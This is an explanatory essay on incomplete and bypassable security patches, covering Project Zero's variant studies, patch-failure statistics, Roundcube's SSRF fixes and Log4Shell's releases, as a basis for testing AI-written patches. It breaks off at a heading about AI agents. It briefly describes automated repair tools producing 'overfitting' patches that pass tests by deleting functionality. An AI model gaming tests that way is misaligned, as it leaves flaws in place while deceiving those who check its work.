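# Incomplete and bypassable security fixes as a test of AI-written patches

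## What a complete security fix must do

A vulnerability is a flaw in a program that lets an attacker read, change or block something they shouldn't be able to. A security fix, or patch, is a change to the program's source code meant to remove the flaw. Many patches stop only the reported attack and leave the flaw reachable by a slightly different route, which attackers have repeatedly gone on to use. In 2025 and 2026, AI systems began writing security patches too, some for software that many other products depend on. Past failures in human-written patches can help us test AI-written ones, but first we need some agreement on what a good patch is and how to recognize one.

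### From report to advisory

Someone who finds a flaw in an open-source project reports it privately to the maintainers, normally with a proof of concept (PoC), an input or small program that demonstrates the vulnerability. The maintainers decide whether the flaw is a vulnerability or an ordinary bug. A short guide from CNCF (2026), a foundation that hosts open-source cloud software, puts this step before any work on a patch. The maintainers then write the patch privately and may ask the reporter to help develop and test it, according to GitHub's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD) for open source projects* (2022). Ideally, a second maintainer reviews the patch before the project releases it with an advisory, a public notice that tells users to update. Disclosure often has a deadline. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Outbound Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, for example, allows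 at most 90 days before public disclosure.

The drawback of this secrecy is that only a handful of people see the patch before it becomes public. Attackers can then compare the old code with the new to learn where the flaw was. If the project is upstream, meaning that other products copy its software or build on it, all of those products inherit its mistakes.

Most important publicly disclosed vulnerabilities get a CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) number. The CVE Program authorises organisations, many of them the software's own suppliers, to assign the numbers and publish a record for each. The program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2026) require the record to appear within 72 hours of the assigning organisation disclosing the number. The rules allow discretion over whether the insecurity left by an incomplete fix gets a new number or keeps the old one, so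 counting CVE numbers will miss some failed fixes.

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) keeps a much shorter list of flaws that attackers are known to use, the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalog. It dates from 2021, when a directive first gave federal agencies deadlines for patching the flaws on it, according to SecurityWeek's *CISA Directs Federal Agencies to Prioritize Security Patches Based on Risk*. CISA added 324 flaws in 2026 up to 27 November, compared with 245 in all of 2025, according to KBY Technologies' *CISA KEV 2026* (2026). In June 2026 CISA (2026) based the urgency of a patch on four factors: whether the flaw is on the list, how exposed the machine is, whether attackers can automate the exploit, and how much they gain from it. A flaw that meets all four criteria must be fixed within three days, CyberScoop reported. An agency that installs an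 incomplete fix within three days meets the deadline but is still open to attack.

### One invented flaw

Suppose a company runs a service that returns a document when an employee types its address. The address "archive" holds personnel files and is off limits, so the programmer wrote a check that refuses that exact word. But the part of the service that looks up addresses ignores capitalization, so an employee who types "Archive" gets the personnel files. The employee reports the request, which serves as the proof of concept (PoC).

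The maintainer adds "Archive" to the refused words. The reported request now fails, and the maintainer closes the ticket. This fix is incomplete because "ARCHIVE" still works. The new spelling is a variant, meaning a different input or code path that exploits the same or a closely related defect. It is also a bypass because it succeeds against the patched service. The root cause, the defect that lets both spellings through, is that the check compares spellings while the rest of the service acts on where the address leads. A better patch would work out where an address leads before deciding whether to refuse it.

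A patch can also cause new problems. An overcautious maintainer might refuse every address that contains "archive", regardless of capitalization, which would stop the botanists from opening "seed-archive", which they use every day. This is a regression, meaning that legitimate behaviour worked before the patch and fails after it. Or the maintainer might rewrite the checking routine and accidentally remove the login check. The patch would then protect the personnel files but let strangers open everything else. This is a weakening, meaning that the patch lowers security somewhere other than at the reported flaw. A weakening is harder to notice than a regression because staff won't complain about a service that still does everything they ask.

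### Coverage and disruption

The first systematic treatment of the subject came from Gu, Barr and colleagues, in *Has the Bug Really Been Fixed?* (2010). They model a bug as the failure of an assertion, a condition that ought always to hold at some point in the program ("no personnel file leaves the service"). They then judge a fix by two measures. Coverage is how far the fix handles all the inputs that trigger the bug, and disruption is how far it makes the program depart from its intended behaviour elsewhere. In slightly simplified notation:

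- *T* is the set of inputs on which the old program violates the assertion.
- *C*, the coverage, is the set of inputs in *T* on which the patched program satisfies it.
- *D*, the disruption, is the set of inputs outside *T* on which the patched program's output differs from the correct output.

An ideal fix has *C* = *T* and *D* empty. In the invented service, there are 128 ways to capitalise a seven-letter word and the original check blocked one, so *T* has 127 members. The first patch covers one of these, while the overzealous patch covers all 127 but also puts "seed-archive" into *D*. Gu and colleagues call one fix better than another only if it covers at least as much and disrupts no more, so by their rule neither patch is better. Anyone who gives patches a single score has to decide how to weigh coverage against disruption, and often leaves that decision unstated.

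The definitions leave a gap that matters for security, because inside *T* they formally require only that the assertion holds. A patch that crashes the service on any of the 127 spellings would count as complete coverage with no disruption, since the personnel files don't leak. But anyone could then shut the service down at will.

For evidence that the problem is common, the researchers read the comments on bugs that programmers had closed and later reopened in three Java projects (Ant, AspectJ and Rhino). Bad fixes accounted for 66% of the reopened bugs in Ant, 73% in AspectJ and 80% in Rhino. Across the wider Apache database, they counted 1,977 bad fixes and 830 duplicate reports of them, together 9% of 31,201 bugs, or about 6% without the duplicates. The true rate is higher by some unknown amount, because a bad fix that nobody noticed never led to a reopened bug. These were also ordinary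 bugs, with no attacker searching for what the fix had missed.

One of their cases, in the JavaScript interpreter Rhino, shows both kinds of failure. Rhino lacked support for a feature that handles calls to undefined methods. The programmer's first fix contained the comment "no idea what to do if it's a TAIL_CALL" and skipped that kind of call, so the bug remained there. The second fix handled every triggering input but broke behavior that had worked. The third fix avoided both problems. The final patch was under 100 lines and took three months to reach.

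The team also built a prototype, Fixation, to catch such fixes. It works backwards along the path the program took on the known bad input, and along similar paths, to find the conditions under which an input reaches the failure. Then it analyses the patched program under those conditions and reports any input that still triggers the bug. It caught all six bad fixes they tried, most in under ten seconds. This is encouraging, but the test was small, and the researchers had first cut each program down by hand to between 17 and 133 lines that used only integers and true-or-false values.

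Maddie Stone of Project Zero, Google's team for finding unknown flaws, developed a related standard by studying real attacks. In *A Year in Review of 0-days Exploited In-The-Wild in 2020*, she examined the 24 zero-days (flaws exploited before a patch existed) that defenders had detected that year. A quarter of them closely resembled flaws that were already public. Stone considers a patch complete only if it is both correct, meaning it no longer allows any exploitation of the vulnerability, and comprehensive, meaning it applies the fix everywhere it is needed, covering all the variants.

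This requires more than coverage does. If the invented company also has a printing service with its own copy of the faulty check, a perfect repair of the document service would meet the 2010 definition but not Stone's. But Stone's two terms don't account for the botanists. A working standard needs both sources. Under it, a complete fix closes the flaw on every route, closes it wherever else it occurs, and leaves the program's other behaviour and defences unchanged.

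### What each kind of evidence can show

The easiest check is to replay the PoC against the patched program. Gu and colleagues observed that programmers usually do this and, if nothing goes wrong, move on. But the replay shows only that the patch handles one member of *T*, so the one-spelling patch passes. Stone found vendors making the same mistake, blocking only the path that the PoC took.

The project's own tests come next. They mostly exercise legitimate behaviour, so they are better at catching regressions than at catching incomplete fixes. Researchers who build automatic repair tools have learned that passing the available tests can be weak evidence of a good fix, and they call a patch that passes "plausible". *ComPass* (2026) calls a plausible patch "correct" only if it is also equivalent in meaning to the fix the developers intended. Any other plausible patch "overfits", meaning that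 it satisfies the tests without solving the problem. Security researchers may call such a patch "semantically incorrect", meaning that it passes the automatic checks but fails to fix the flaw properly or changes the program's intended behaviour.

The gap between plausible and correct patches was once enormous. GenProg, an early tool that altered programs through a form of simulated evolution until their tests passed, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 defects. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) found correct patches for only 2 of the 105. Some of the acceptance tests checked only whether the program reported a normal exit, not what it output. Of the 110 GenProg patches that were actually plausible, 104 amounted to deleting functionality, which tends to stop the test for that functionality from failing.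 Some of the plausible patches from GenProg and two similar tools also introduced new vulnerabilities.

Qi and colleagues then reran GenProg on the defects it had patched wrongly, with repaired test scripts and added tests that exposed the bad patches. It produced no patches at all. The better tests removed the false successes but did not enable GenProg to write correct fixes. GenProg's 2 correct fixes in 105 defects are no guide to what a modern language model can do. But a test suite still checks only a sample of a program's behaviour, and a patch can go wrong anywhere outside that sample. The problem is worse if the patch's author had access to the tests. Smith, Barr and colleagues pointed out in *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (2015) that using the same tests to produce and judge a patch cannot separate a correct patch from an overfitted one.

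Fuzzing runs a program on very many generated inputs, including ones nobody thought to write down. Testers usually pair it with a sanitizer, which is built into a test version of the program and reports memory errors as they happen. Together they are good at finding a second route to the same crash. They are much less useful for flaws that cause no crash, such as the one in the invented service, which returns the personnel files without any error. A fuzzer that finds nothing may also not have run for long enough.

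Differential testing runs two versions of a program on the same inputs and compares their behaviour. Gu and colleagues used a form of it to estimate disruption, treating the old program's behaviour as correct on inputs that don't trigger the bug. This could reveal both the botanists' problem and the missing login check, provided the inputs include a request from someone who isn't logged in. It helps less with coverage, because the old program is wrong on the inputs that matter. A difference there may be what the patch was meant to produce, so someone still has to know the correct behaviour for those inputs.

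A benchmark can judge patches by comparing them with a reference patch, which is a fix known to be right, usually the maintainers' own. *T5APR* (2023), which presents an automatic repair tool, counted a plausible patch as correct if it was identical to the developers' patch or to a publicly reviewed patch from earlier tools, or if the authors judged it equivalent to the developers' patch. One author did the checking and consulted another when unsure. This method is reasonable for ordinary bugs but has a weakness for security fixes, because a patch that matches an incomplete fix is also incomplete.

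So people end up reading the patch. *Smart Contract Repair* (2019) treats manual checking as unavoidable because nobody has a complete formal statement of what the program should do. But human review is also the safeguard most likely to have been in place when past incomplete fixes were released. It works better with a definite method, and Stone (2022) describes three analyses that build on one another. Root cause analysis identifies the underlying defect, variant analysis looks for similar vulnerabilities elsewhere, and patch analysis compares the proposed fix with the root cause. Stone also wants vendors to show their planned fix to the person who reported the vulnerability while it is still easy to change.

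A mathematical proof can cover every input, which testing cannot, but it establishes only the property that somebody wrote down. A proof that the document service never returns a personnel file would be useful, but it would establish nothing about the printing service, the botanists or the login check.

### Why past incomplete fixes make good tests

A fix that failed in public leaves a record that people evaluating patches normally lack: the vulnerable code, the original PoC, the maintainers' first attempt, the bypass that defeated it, and usually a second patch. An examiner can give an AI system the vulnerable code and the first report, let it write a fix, and then try the bypass. The bypass serves as what program repair researchers call a held-out test, one that wasn't used to make the patch. *Automated Patch Assessment for Program Repair at Scale* (2019) notes that overfitting patches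 can fail held-out tests. The bypass also tests for a mistake that real maintainers made, so the test isn't contrived.

If the known bypass works against an AI-written patch, the patch is incomplete, but a failed bypass doesn't show that the patch is complete. The patch may have covered only one more member of *T*. Whoever found the bypass was looking for holes in the maintainers' patch, and a patch built differently may have holes elsewhere. The bypass also doesn't test for regressions or weakenings, which need separate checks.

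Another problem is that language models learn from public text and code, which may well include the final fix for a well-known flaw and articles explaining what the first fix missed. A model could then reproduce the right answer from memory, an effect researchers have tried to measure, and its score would be weak evidence of how well it handles newly reported flaws. Testing only on cases that became public after the model's training data ends avoids this, but it leaves far fewer cases, and they have to be chosen again for every new model.

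## How often human fixes fail: Project Zero's exploited variants and the 2026 advisory count

Researchers' figures for failed human-written security fixes range from 0.2% to 50%, mostly because they are percentages of different things, so there is no single failure rate. Some researchers started from real attacks and looked back for an earlier flaw, some followed patches forward through a project's history, and others searched advisories for admissions that a fix had failed.

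### Attacks that resembled old ones

Stone identified the six variants among the 24 zero-days of 2020 by comparing each with an older flaw that had much the same defect. For each pair, she described the defect and showed what an attacker would have had to change to get from the older flaw to the new one, which was sometimes a line or two of code.

Not all six cases involve a bad patch. In 2014 someone reported a flaw in Microsoft's copy of Adobe's font code. Apple had long kept its own copy, and attackers exploited a closely related flaw there in 2020. Stone isn't sure it was reasonable to expect Apple to pick up the earlier fix. She also doubts that attackers ever used the Firefox flaw on her list. On the details she gives, at least three of the six (in Internet Explorer, Windows printing and the font library FreeType) clearly followed a patch that had left a similar attack possible.

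Stone separately lists three exploited flaws whose own patches failed. Two of them, in Internet Explorer and Windows printing, are also among the six, so the two lists cover seven flaws in total. The third, in Chrome, may not belong to the 24, because Google patched it in November 2019, before anyone knew attackers were using it. That patch relied on an assumption about how loops behave that doesn't always hold. Google's second, more cautious patch closed the gap but introduced another vulnerability.

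The Internet Explorer case is the longest. The browser's old script engine, JScript, has a garbage collector that frees memory a script no longer needs. In this family of flaws, the collector failed to track a variable still in use, so a script could keep using memory the engine had already freed.

- In December 2018 defenders found attackers exploiting the first flaw.
- In September 2019 they found attackers exploiting the same kind of flaw in another part of the engine. Microsoft's patch for this one simply didn't work, and the original PoC still succeeded afterwards.
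- In November 2019 Microsoft released a second patch for the September flaw, which also fixed a variant.
- In January 2020 defenders caught attackers using another variant, very close to the September one.
- In April 2020 Microsoft patched yet another. Its bulletin first listed the flaw as exploited and the next day said that it wasn't.

Google's Threat Analysis Group attributed the exploits for the first four flaws to a single attacker, who used the same technique each time. The September patch differs from the others. Replaying the proof of concept, the weakest check available, would have caught its failure.

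Stone repeated the exercise for the first half of 2022. By 15 June defenders had detected and disclosed 18 zero-days, and at least nine were variants of flaws that vendors had already patched. Four of the nine were variants of zero-days from 2021, so attackers had returned to those flaws within about a year. The share of variants rose from a quarter in the earlier period to a half, but chance could explain the difference with numbers this small, and Stone described the findings for the two periods as very similar.

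Those nine went wrong in several ways. In a Windows case and a Chromium case, the patch blocked the PoC's path but didn't fix the root cause. In an iOS case, the programmer checked whether a size was too large but not whether it was too small. The Google Pixel flaw had also occurred in a different Linux subsystem. In two cases, the original patch worked until a later change undid it. The developers of WebKit, the engine inside Safari, fixed their bug in 2013 and undid the fix in 2016, and attackers were using the bug by 2022. Any test run in 2013 would have passed, which is a good reason to keep the PoC in the project's permanent test suite.

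We can't work out from either review what share of patches fail, because both count attacks, not patches. Half of all detected zero-days could be variants even if only one patch in a thousand were incomplete, as long as attackers were good at finding the incomplete ones. Both reviews also leave out attacks that nobody detected, and variants may make up a different share of those.

### Following patches forward

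Li and Paxson (2017), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Security Patches*, came closer to measuring how often fixes fail. They started with the 80,741 vulnerabilities listed in the US government's National Vulnerability Database in December 2016, and kept those whose entries linked to a fix in a public repository run on Git, the most popular system for recording changes to code. This gave them 4,080 fixes for 3,094 vulnerabilities in 682 projects, with the Linux kernel heavily represented.

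The database rarely records what happens to a vulnerability after publishing its entry, so Li and Paxson searched each project's history for later changes whose descriptions cited either the CVE number or the original fix. They found more than one change for 22% of the vulnerabilities. After they excluded cases where developers had split one fix into pieces and submitted them all within a day, 440 vulnerabilities remained, or 14.2% of the total.

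They then picked 50 of the 440 at random and read the changes. The first fix was incomplete in 26 cases and introduced new errors in 17, with four cases in both groups. The other 11 had only harmless follow-ups, such as added tests or documentation. This sample suggests that about 7% of security fixes were incomplete (52% of 14.2%) and about 5% introduced new errors (34% of 14.2%). They call the second group "regressive", but it is broader than regression as used here, because a new error could also be a weakening.

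The sample of 50 is small, and the usual 95% margin of error puts the 7% between about 5% and 9%. Undercounting is probably the larger error. Li and Paxson treat both figures as underestimates because they could find a second patch only if its author mentioned the first one or the CVE number, and because the newest patches in their data had had little time to fail.

Other researchers have had the same trouble. *Characteristics, Root Causes, and Detection of Incomplete Security Bug Fixes* (2025) reports just 26 incomplete security fixes in the Linux kernel from a search of 17 bug trackers and vulnerability databases. The links in CVE records didn't help, because they lead to the patch presented as the fix and never to later corrections. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), who examined 1,646 multi-patch fixes by hand for *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, found that even with the whole sequence of patches,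 it can be hard to tell when the flaw is finally gone.

In Li and Paxson's study, developers typically took 33 days to repair a patch that had introduced errors, but 181.5 days to complete an incomplete one. This is probably because users notice and report broken features, while a remaining vulnerability can go unnoticed until someone looks for it. If AI-written patches follow the same pattern, a first month without reported problems will be some evidence that a patch caused no regressions, but very little evidence that it fully fixed the vulnerability.

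### The jump in 2026

Oren Yomtov, a researcher at Terra Security, began counting broken fixes because his team kept running into them and he worried that its own sample was misleading. He published the results in October 2026 as *How security patches became maps for attackers*. *Incomplete security patches show hackers where to look next* (Markovic, 2026) reports that his team searched every published CVE record and every GitHub-reviewed advisory for fixes that a later advisory described as incomplete or open to a bypass. Among open-source fixes on GitHub, the share later reported broken had been low and steady for years, but it rose about eightfold in 2026.

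Antipov (2026), in *Linux чинят, а дыр становится больше*, reports that about 0.2% of the fixes in GitHub advisories from 2019 to 2025 were followed by a new warning of this kind within 90 days, compared with 2.3% in 2026. That is a more than elevenfold rise, the figure in Antipov's headline. Rounding explains only part of the gap between eleven and eight, since the unrounded percentages could give a ratio no lower than about nine. The rise is large on any of these numbers, but either the 0.2% is imprecise or Terra compared slightly different things.

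Antipov also reports a figure for the Linux kernel that is easy to confuse with these. As of 8 October, 3.2% of the kernel's recorded vulnerabilities had come from code added to fix another vulnerability. In two frequently changed parts of the kernel, which handle file sharing and network traffic, the share was about 10%. This is a share of vulnerabilities, so it doesn't mean that one patch in ten failed there. It does show that people make the same mistake as the invented maintainer did with the login check. In one real case, a 2023 change disrupted how the kernel tracks open files that programs pass to each other. The fix for that could hang the kernel, and the next fix was incomplete.

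Yomtov's other main finding is that fixes for flaws on CISA's list of those known to be exploited are later reported broken about four times as often as fixes for other flaws from the same vendors. Because the comparison is within each vendor, attackers' preference for companies that write poor patches can't alone explain the gap. Yomtov thinks the likely reason is that more people study the patch for an exploited flaw, so more of them find what it missed. That seems plausible, but vendors may also rush fixes when attacks are under way, and the ratio doesn't show how much each contributes.

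### Roundcube and lists of blocked inputs

Yomtov found that broken fixes are concentrated in a few classes of flaw. One is server-side request forgery (SSRF), in which an outsider gets a server to contact an address that the outsider can't reach directly, such as a machine inside the company's network. Another is prototype pollution, in which an attacker alters properties that the objects in a JavaScript program share. According to Antipov, SSRF is 4.6 times as common among failed fixes as among CVEs in general, and prototype pollution is 11 times as common. PentesterLab (2026), which teaches people to find vulnerabilities, also saw a concentration in SSRF when reading patches one at a time. The bypassable fixes its author found over the past year clustered in SSRF and in directory traversal, where an attacker reaches files outside the folder the program is supposed to stay in.

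Roundcube is an open-source webmail program. In March 2026, its developers fixed a server-side request forgery (SSRF) flaw by blocking links to private addresses, which only work inside a local network. But the check missed some of the ways to write a private address, as well as ordinary domain names that lead to one. It took fixes for three more CVEs, in May, July and August, to close those gaps.

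Roundcube's flaw resembles the one in the invented document service, with network addresses in place of capital letters. They share a root cause, since Roundcube's check looked at how an address was written and not at where it led. The usual fix for these vulnerability classes is a blocklist, a list of inputs to refuse. An attacker can bypass it with any form of bad input that its author didn't anticipate. Adding more spellings to the list doesn't fix the root cause.

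Past flaws like this one are good test cases for AI-written patches because the tempting fix is short, stops the reported attack, and fails for a reason an examiner can state before looking at the patch. The test should include other kinds of flaws too, since a model that had only learned to avoid blocklists would do well on SSRF and could still be poor at memory errors.

### What could lie behind the rise

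Terra's count provides no evidence that AI systems wrote the broken fixes, because the pattern Terra searched for records whether a fix failed, not who or what wrote it. Terra didn't blame AI directly, according to Kobie (2026), in *Hackers are using patches to create vulnerability 'maps'*. The count jumped in the spring of 2026, at about the time Anthropic and OpenAI announced models built for security work, but the companies released those models only later and only to approved partners. Antipov also warns that two trends moving together don't show that AI caused the rise in failed fixes.

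A better-supported explanation is that far more people were looking, many of them with AI tools. GitHub published 1,560 reviewed advisories in May 2026, five times its normal monthly output, according to *The Same Bug Was True and False in the Same Week*, a newsletter from Pixee, which sells automated fixes. Private vulnerability reports rose from roughly 550 a week in January to more than 3,000. Volume alone wouldn't raise Terra's percentage, because if fixes and bypass reports both grew fivefold, the share would stay the same. More scrutiny of each fix would raise it, and AI has made that scrutiny easier. Antipov mentions specialists who, with AI's help, took apart a patch from the router maker MikroTik within an hour in September. In August, someone found a bypass for a patch to the print-management program PaperCut less than a day after the first update.

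Li and Paxson's figures make this explanation more convincing. They estimated that at least 7% of security fixes were incomplete and that developers typically took half a year to finish them. If the same held for later years, somewhat less than 3.5% of fixes should have been found incomplete within 90 days. Terra's figure for 2019 to 2025 is far lower, at 0.2%, so advisories probably missed most of the broken fixes in those years. Its 2.3% for 2026 is still within the expected range, so the whole rise could have come from people finding and reporting failures that had always occurred, without any change in patch quality. This comparison is rough, since Li and Paxson read code changes from 2005 to 2016 and Terra read advisories, but the gap between 0.2% and the expected rate is more than tenfold.

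The percentage also depends on how advisories are worded, because Terra's method finds a broken fix only if a later advisory acknowledges it, and many don't. For example, when Microsoft fixed a bypass of its February 2026 patch for Windows Shell, it didn't mention the earlier CVE in the new advisory. Some bypasses never get an advisory of their own. The PentesterLab author, who reports bypasses before publishing anything, says the work rarely gets a thank-you and even more rarely a CVE. If more maintainers began in 2026 to say that they were correcting an earlier fix, the percentage would rise even if no more fixes failed than before.

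The fixes may also have got worse. Maintainers who receive five or six times as many reports have less time for each one, and some may well have had an AI system write their fixes. To find out, someone would have to take a random sample of fixes from before and after the spring of 2026, establish whether a person or an AI system wrote each one, and examine them all with equal effort. Until then, Terra's count is good evidence that incomplete fixes are now found sooner, but weak evidence about anything else, including whether fixes have got worse.

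### Why people release incomplete fixes

Vendors would probably cite time pressure first. Stone accepts that protecting users quickly can conflict with fixing a flaw thoroughly, and she points to staffing, incentives and release schedules as areas where companies may need to invest. A narrow patch is quicker to write and easier to review and approve. Li and Paxson found that the median security fix changed 7 lines, compared with 16 for other bug fixes, and that 59% of security fixes stayed within a single function, compared with 42% of the others. A small patch can be sound, but when the same defect occurs in five places, as it did in JScript, changing seven lines in one function is unlikely to fix them all.

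Narrow testing lets these patches through. In the Windows printing case, an attacker could send a message containing raw memory addresses and make a more privileged program copy data to and from them. Microsoft's June 2020 patch replaced the addresses with offsets, which are distances from a starting point. According to Stone, this left the flaw in place and only changed how an attacker would trigger it. A tester who replayed the old exploit would presumably have seen it fail and accepted the patch. Microsoft learned of the problem in September and in January 2021 released a fuller patch that checks that every copy stays inside the message's own buffer. Stone also puts some of the blame on the people who report flaws, because they often don't go back to see how the patch works.

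Both problems are worse when nobody has worked out the root cause. Yomtov argues that a patch that blocks only the reported input makes the bug look fixed and shows attackers what the defender thought the bug was. FreeType is the clearest example in Stone's 2020 review. In 2014 a Project Zero researcher reported that an oversized image inside a font could make the library set aside too little memory. The developers added a sensible limit on the image's width and height, but they applied it after the program had converted both numbers to a smaller format, which can turn a very large number into a small one. Attackers exploited that conversion in 2020, and the developers then moved the check earlier so that it tested the original numbers. Stone writes that putting the check there in 2014 would have prevented both ways of triggering the overflow.

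## Log4Shell: four releases in 2021, and AI agents given a related flaw

Unlike the FreeType developers, who put a correct check in the wrong place, the Log4j maintainers had to decide in 2021 whether to restrict a dangerous feature or turn it off. They tried restricting it first, and attackers got past the restriction.

Log4j is a free library that Java programs use to keep a log, a running record of events such as logins and errors. Volunteers maintain it under the Apache Software Foundation, and thousands of software packages include it. Log4Shell is the nickname of CVE-2021-44228, a flaw that let an outsider run code on a server by getting it to log a certain piece of text.

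### How logged text came to run code

Log4j has placeholders called lookups. An operator can write a placeholder for the computer's name, for example, and Log4j fills in the real name in the log. This is safe as long as only operators write placeholders, but Log4j also filled in any placeholder it found in logged messages, which often contain text from strangers, such as a user name or a search term.

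In July 2013 an outside contributor offered a new lookup based on JNDI (the Java Naming and Directory Interface), a standard part of Java that fetches data and objects by name, often from another machine. The maintainers accepted it within about a day, apparently unaware that a JNDI query could return code that Java would then run. An attacker could therefore send text with a placeholder that pointed to their own server, and Log4j would contact that server and run the code it returned.

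Prechelt and Fischer (2026), in *More Secure Software Development via Cultural Analysis*, traced how the Log4Shell flaw got through. To see the danger, a maintainer had to know both that lookups worked inside messages and that JNDI could load code. The fact about JNDI was obscure even among Java programmers, but the maintainers did hear about lookups in messages. In November 2014 a user, Moritz Löser, complained that Log4j was altering the text he logged, and asked for a switch to control this, probably off by default. Nobody discussed his request for sixteen months. In August 2016 the maintainers added an option to turn lookups off in a particular log format, but left them on by default. Prechelt and Fischer conclude that Log4Shell wouldn't have existed if the default had been off. By 2018 Ralph Goers, who had accepted the JNDI lookup, was asking colleagues where Log4j used JNDI.

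### Four releases in eighteen days

An engineer at Alibaba reported the flaw on 24 November 2021. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022), an official US inquiry, describes what followed. Apache judged that it couldn't keep a flaw in such widely used software secret, and worked on the fix in public from 29 November. On 9 December a Chinese security company posted a redacted screenshot of a working exploit. The company had analysed Apache's trial release, so the Board thinks someone may have found the flaw by reading the fix, but it couldn't confirm this. Apache brought the official release forward to 10 December.

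Three more releases had come out by 28 December. The table uses the Board's dates for when each flaw became public and the severity scores (out of 10) from Apache's security page.

| Release | Flaw it addressed | Made public | Score | What an attacker needed | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.15.0 | CVE-2021-44228 | 10 December | 10.0 | Control of text that the program logs | Attacker runs code |
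| 2.16.0 | CVE-2021-45046 | 14 December | 9.0, at first 3.7 | Control of a stored value, such as a login name, and an unusual log format | Attacker runs code |
| 2.17.0 | CVE-2021-45105 | 18 December | 5.9 | The same | Program crashes |
| 2.17.1 | CVE-2021-44832 | 28 December | 6.6 | Permission to change the logging configuration | Attacker runs code |

Version 2.15.0 switched off lookups in messages by default, though operators could switch them back on. It also kept JNDI available but restricted it with an allowlist, which by default let it connect only to the machine the program was running on. The developers had filed this work under the title "Limit the protocols JNDI can use and restrict LDAP". LDAP, a common protocol for querying directories of users or machines, was the usual route for the attack.

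Version 2.15.0 switched off lookups in messages but not in log formats, which left a way around the fix. An operator can put a lookup in the format to make Log4j print a value the program has stored, such as the current user's login name, on every line. Menon, in *JNDI lookups in layout (not message patterns) enabled in Log4j2 < 2.16.0*, warned users that if the stored value itself contained a lookup, Log4j would carry that out too. An attacker who controlled the value could therefore reach JNDI again.

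Apache initially scored this flaw 3.7 and described it as denial of service, meaning that an attacker could make the program unavailable. The allowlist was supposed to stop anything worse, but researchers found ways around it. Praetorian, a security company, reported stealing data from a program that ran 2.15.0, according to TechTarget's *Log4j gets a second update as security woes pile up*. Apache then raised the score to 9.0. It still rated the attack as complex to carry out, but it changed the impact from low on availability alone to high on confidentiality, integrity and availability. Attackers could run code remotely in some environments, and researchers had done so on macOS and three versions of Linux. CVE Details' *Apache Log4j 2.0* lists the flaw as exploited and used for ransomware. An organisation that prioritised updates by the original score could reasonably have postponed this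 one.

Some of Apache's advice for people who couldn't upgrade also failed. Apache had suggested settings that turned off lookups in messages, including the option from 2016, but withdrew the advice because log formats and some other code paths still triggered lookups. It kept a cruder workaround, which was to delete the JNDI lookup from the library. This stopped the remote code, but attackers could still trigger other lookups, which might crash the program or copy private data into the log.

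Version 2.16.0 came out on 13 December, three days after 2.15.0. It removed message lookups and turned JNDI off by default. In the announcement, Apache said that leaving JNDI enabled was an "undue risk", but also that removing message lookups wasn't required to fix CVE-2021-44228. Visser, in *Update Log4j to 2.16.0*, repeated this assurance for Flink, a data-processing project that uses Log4j. The assurance was true only if the bypass counted as a separate flaw, and a later edition of Apache's list superseded even that by giving 2.17.0 as the version that fixed both flaws. Apache probably made this change because an operator who turned JNDI back on in 2.16.0 could still make LDAP connections. Anyone comparing an AI-written patch with "the maintainers' fix" for Log4Shell therefore has to choose between these three releases.

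Version 2.17.0 fixed a flaw that let a placeholder refer to itself, which made Log4j keep expanding it until the program crashed. The new version expanded nested placeholders only in the configuration and removed support for LDAP from JNDI. Version 2.17.1 fixed a flaw in the component that writes logs to a database. Someone who could edit the logging configuration could point this component at a JNDI address and have it load remote code. Apache limited the component to the "java" protocol, which names resources inside the program's own environment, and disabled its use of JNDI by default.

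### One bypass and two older flaws

Of the flaws fixed in the three later releases, only CVE-2021-45046 was a bypass of the first fix. It again let an outsider run code by sending text that reached JNDI.

The other two flaws were older than Log4Shell. The JNDI lookup first appeared in test version 2.0-beta9, but Apache lists the database flaw as present from 2.0-beta7 and the self-reference flaw from 2.0-alpha1, the first test version. Even a perfect repair of the JNDI lookup would have left both in place. They were discovered in December 2021 because so many people were suddenly reading Log4j's code.

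The database flaw is barely relevant here, since anyone who can edit a server's logging configuration already has a good deal of control over the server. Apache's *Security* page now rules out reports that assume this kind of access.

The self-reference flaw is harder to classify. It doesn't involve JNDI and can only crash the program, but it has the same underlying cause as Log4Shell: Log4j evaluated placeholders in untrusted text. If the maintainers had treated that as the root cause on 10 December and stopped it everywhere, they would have closed three of the four flaws at once. Instead, they stopped it on the reported route and restricted what an attacker could do on the others. It would be unfair to judge the first fix by all four CVEs, but I'd count the self-reference flaw as a near miss that a better root cause analysis would have caught.

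### Restricting a feature or switching it off

Restricting a feature keeps it working for people who rely on it, but the protection depends on how well its developers anticipated what attackers would try. Log4j's allowlist was a sounder design than Roundcube's list of blocked addresses because it refused everything it didn't expressly permit, but it still failed. Apache later called it a "best-effort attempt" and told users not to rely on it. Switching JNDI off protects the program whichever route the attacker's text takes, so the maintainers no longer have to find every route first.

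This is an advantage in a library of about 480,000 lines. The same project released another incomplete fix in 2026, for a much milder flaw that produced malformed log records. Apache explained that the fix "did not cover all code paths".

The stronger choice broke features that had worked. From 2.16.0, nobody could use lookups in messages, even if they wanted to. Operators with JNDI lookups in their configuration had to switch JNDI back on, and from 2.17.0 they couldn't use LDAP with it. Apache told anyone who relied on JNDI for sending logs through Java's messaging system to avoid 2.16.0 and use a version such as 2.17.0. Each of these changes is a deliberate regression in the sense used here.

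Apache defended itself in release notes that appear in Vumetric's *Apache takes off, nukes insecure feature at the heart of Log4j* (2021), saying that the large majority of users were unlikely to be using JNDI. That is probably right, but Apache had no way to check. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, there is no comprehensive list of Log4j's users.

Restricting first also made more work for organisations that had rushed to install 2.15.0. They had to patch again within days, and the Board describes "patching fatigue" among the people doing the work. One federal department spent 33,000 hours on its response to Log4j, though most of that might have been necessary even with a perfect first fix.

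Time pressure probably explains part of the maintainers' choice, since they had 16 days between the report and the release. Prechelt and Fischer argue that the Log4j team's strong preference for more functionality over less also played a part. They note that even version 2.15.0 deactivated message lookups without removing them. Goers and another leading maintainer agreed with this analysis, although Goers thought the preference was a side effect of wanting a large and active community of contributors.

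### What the AI agents did

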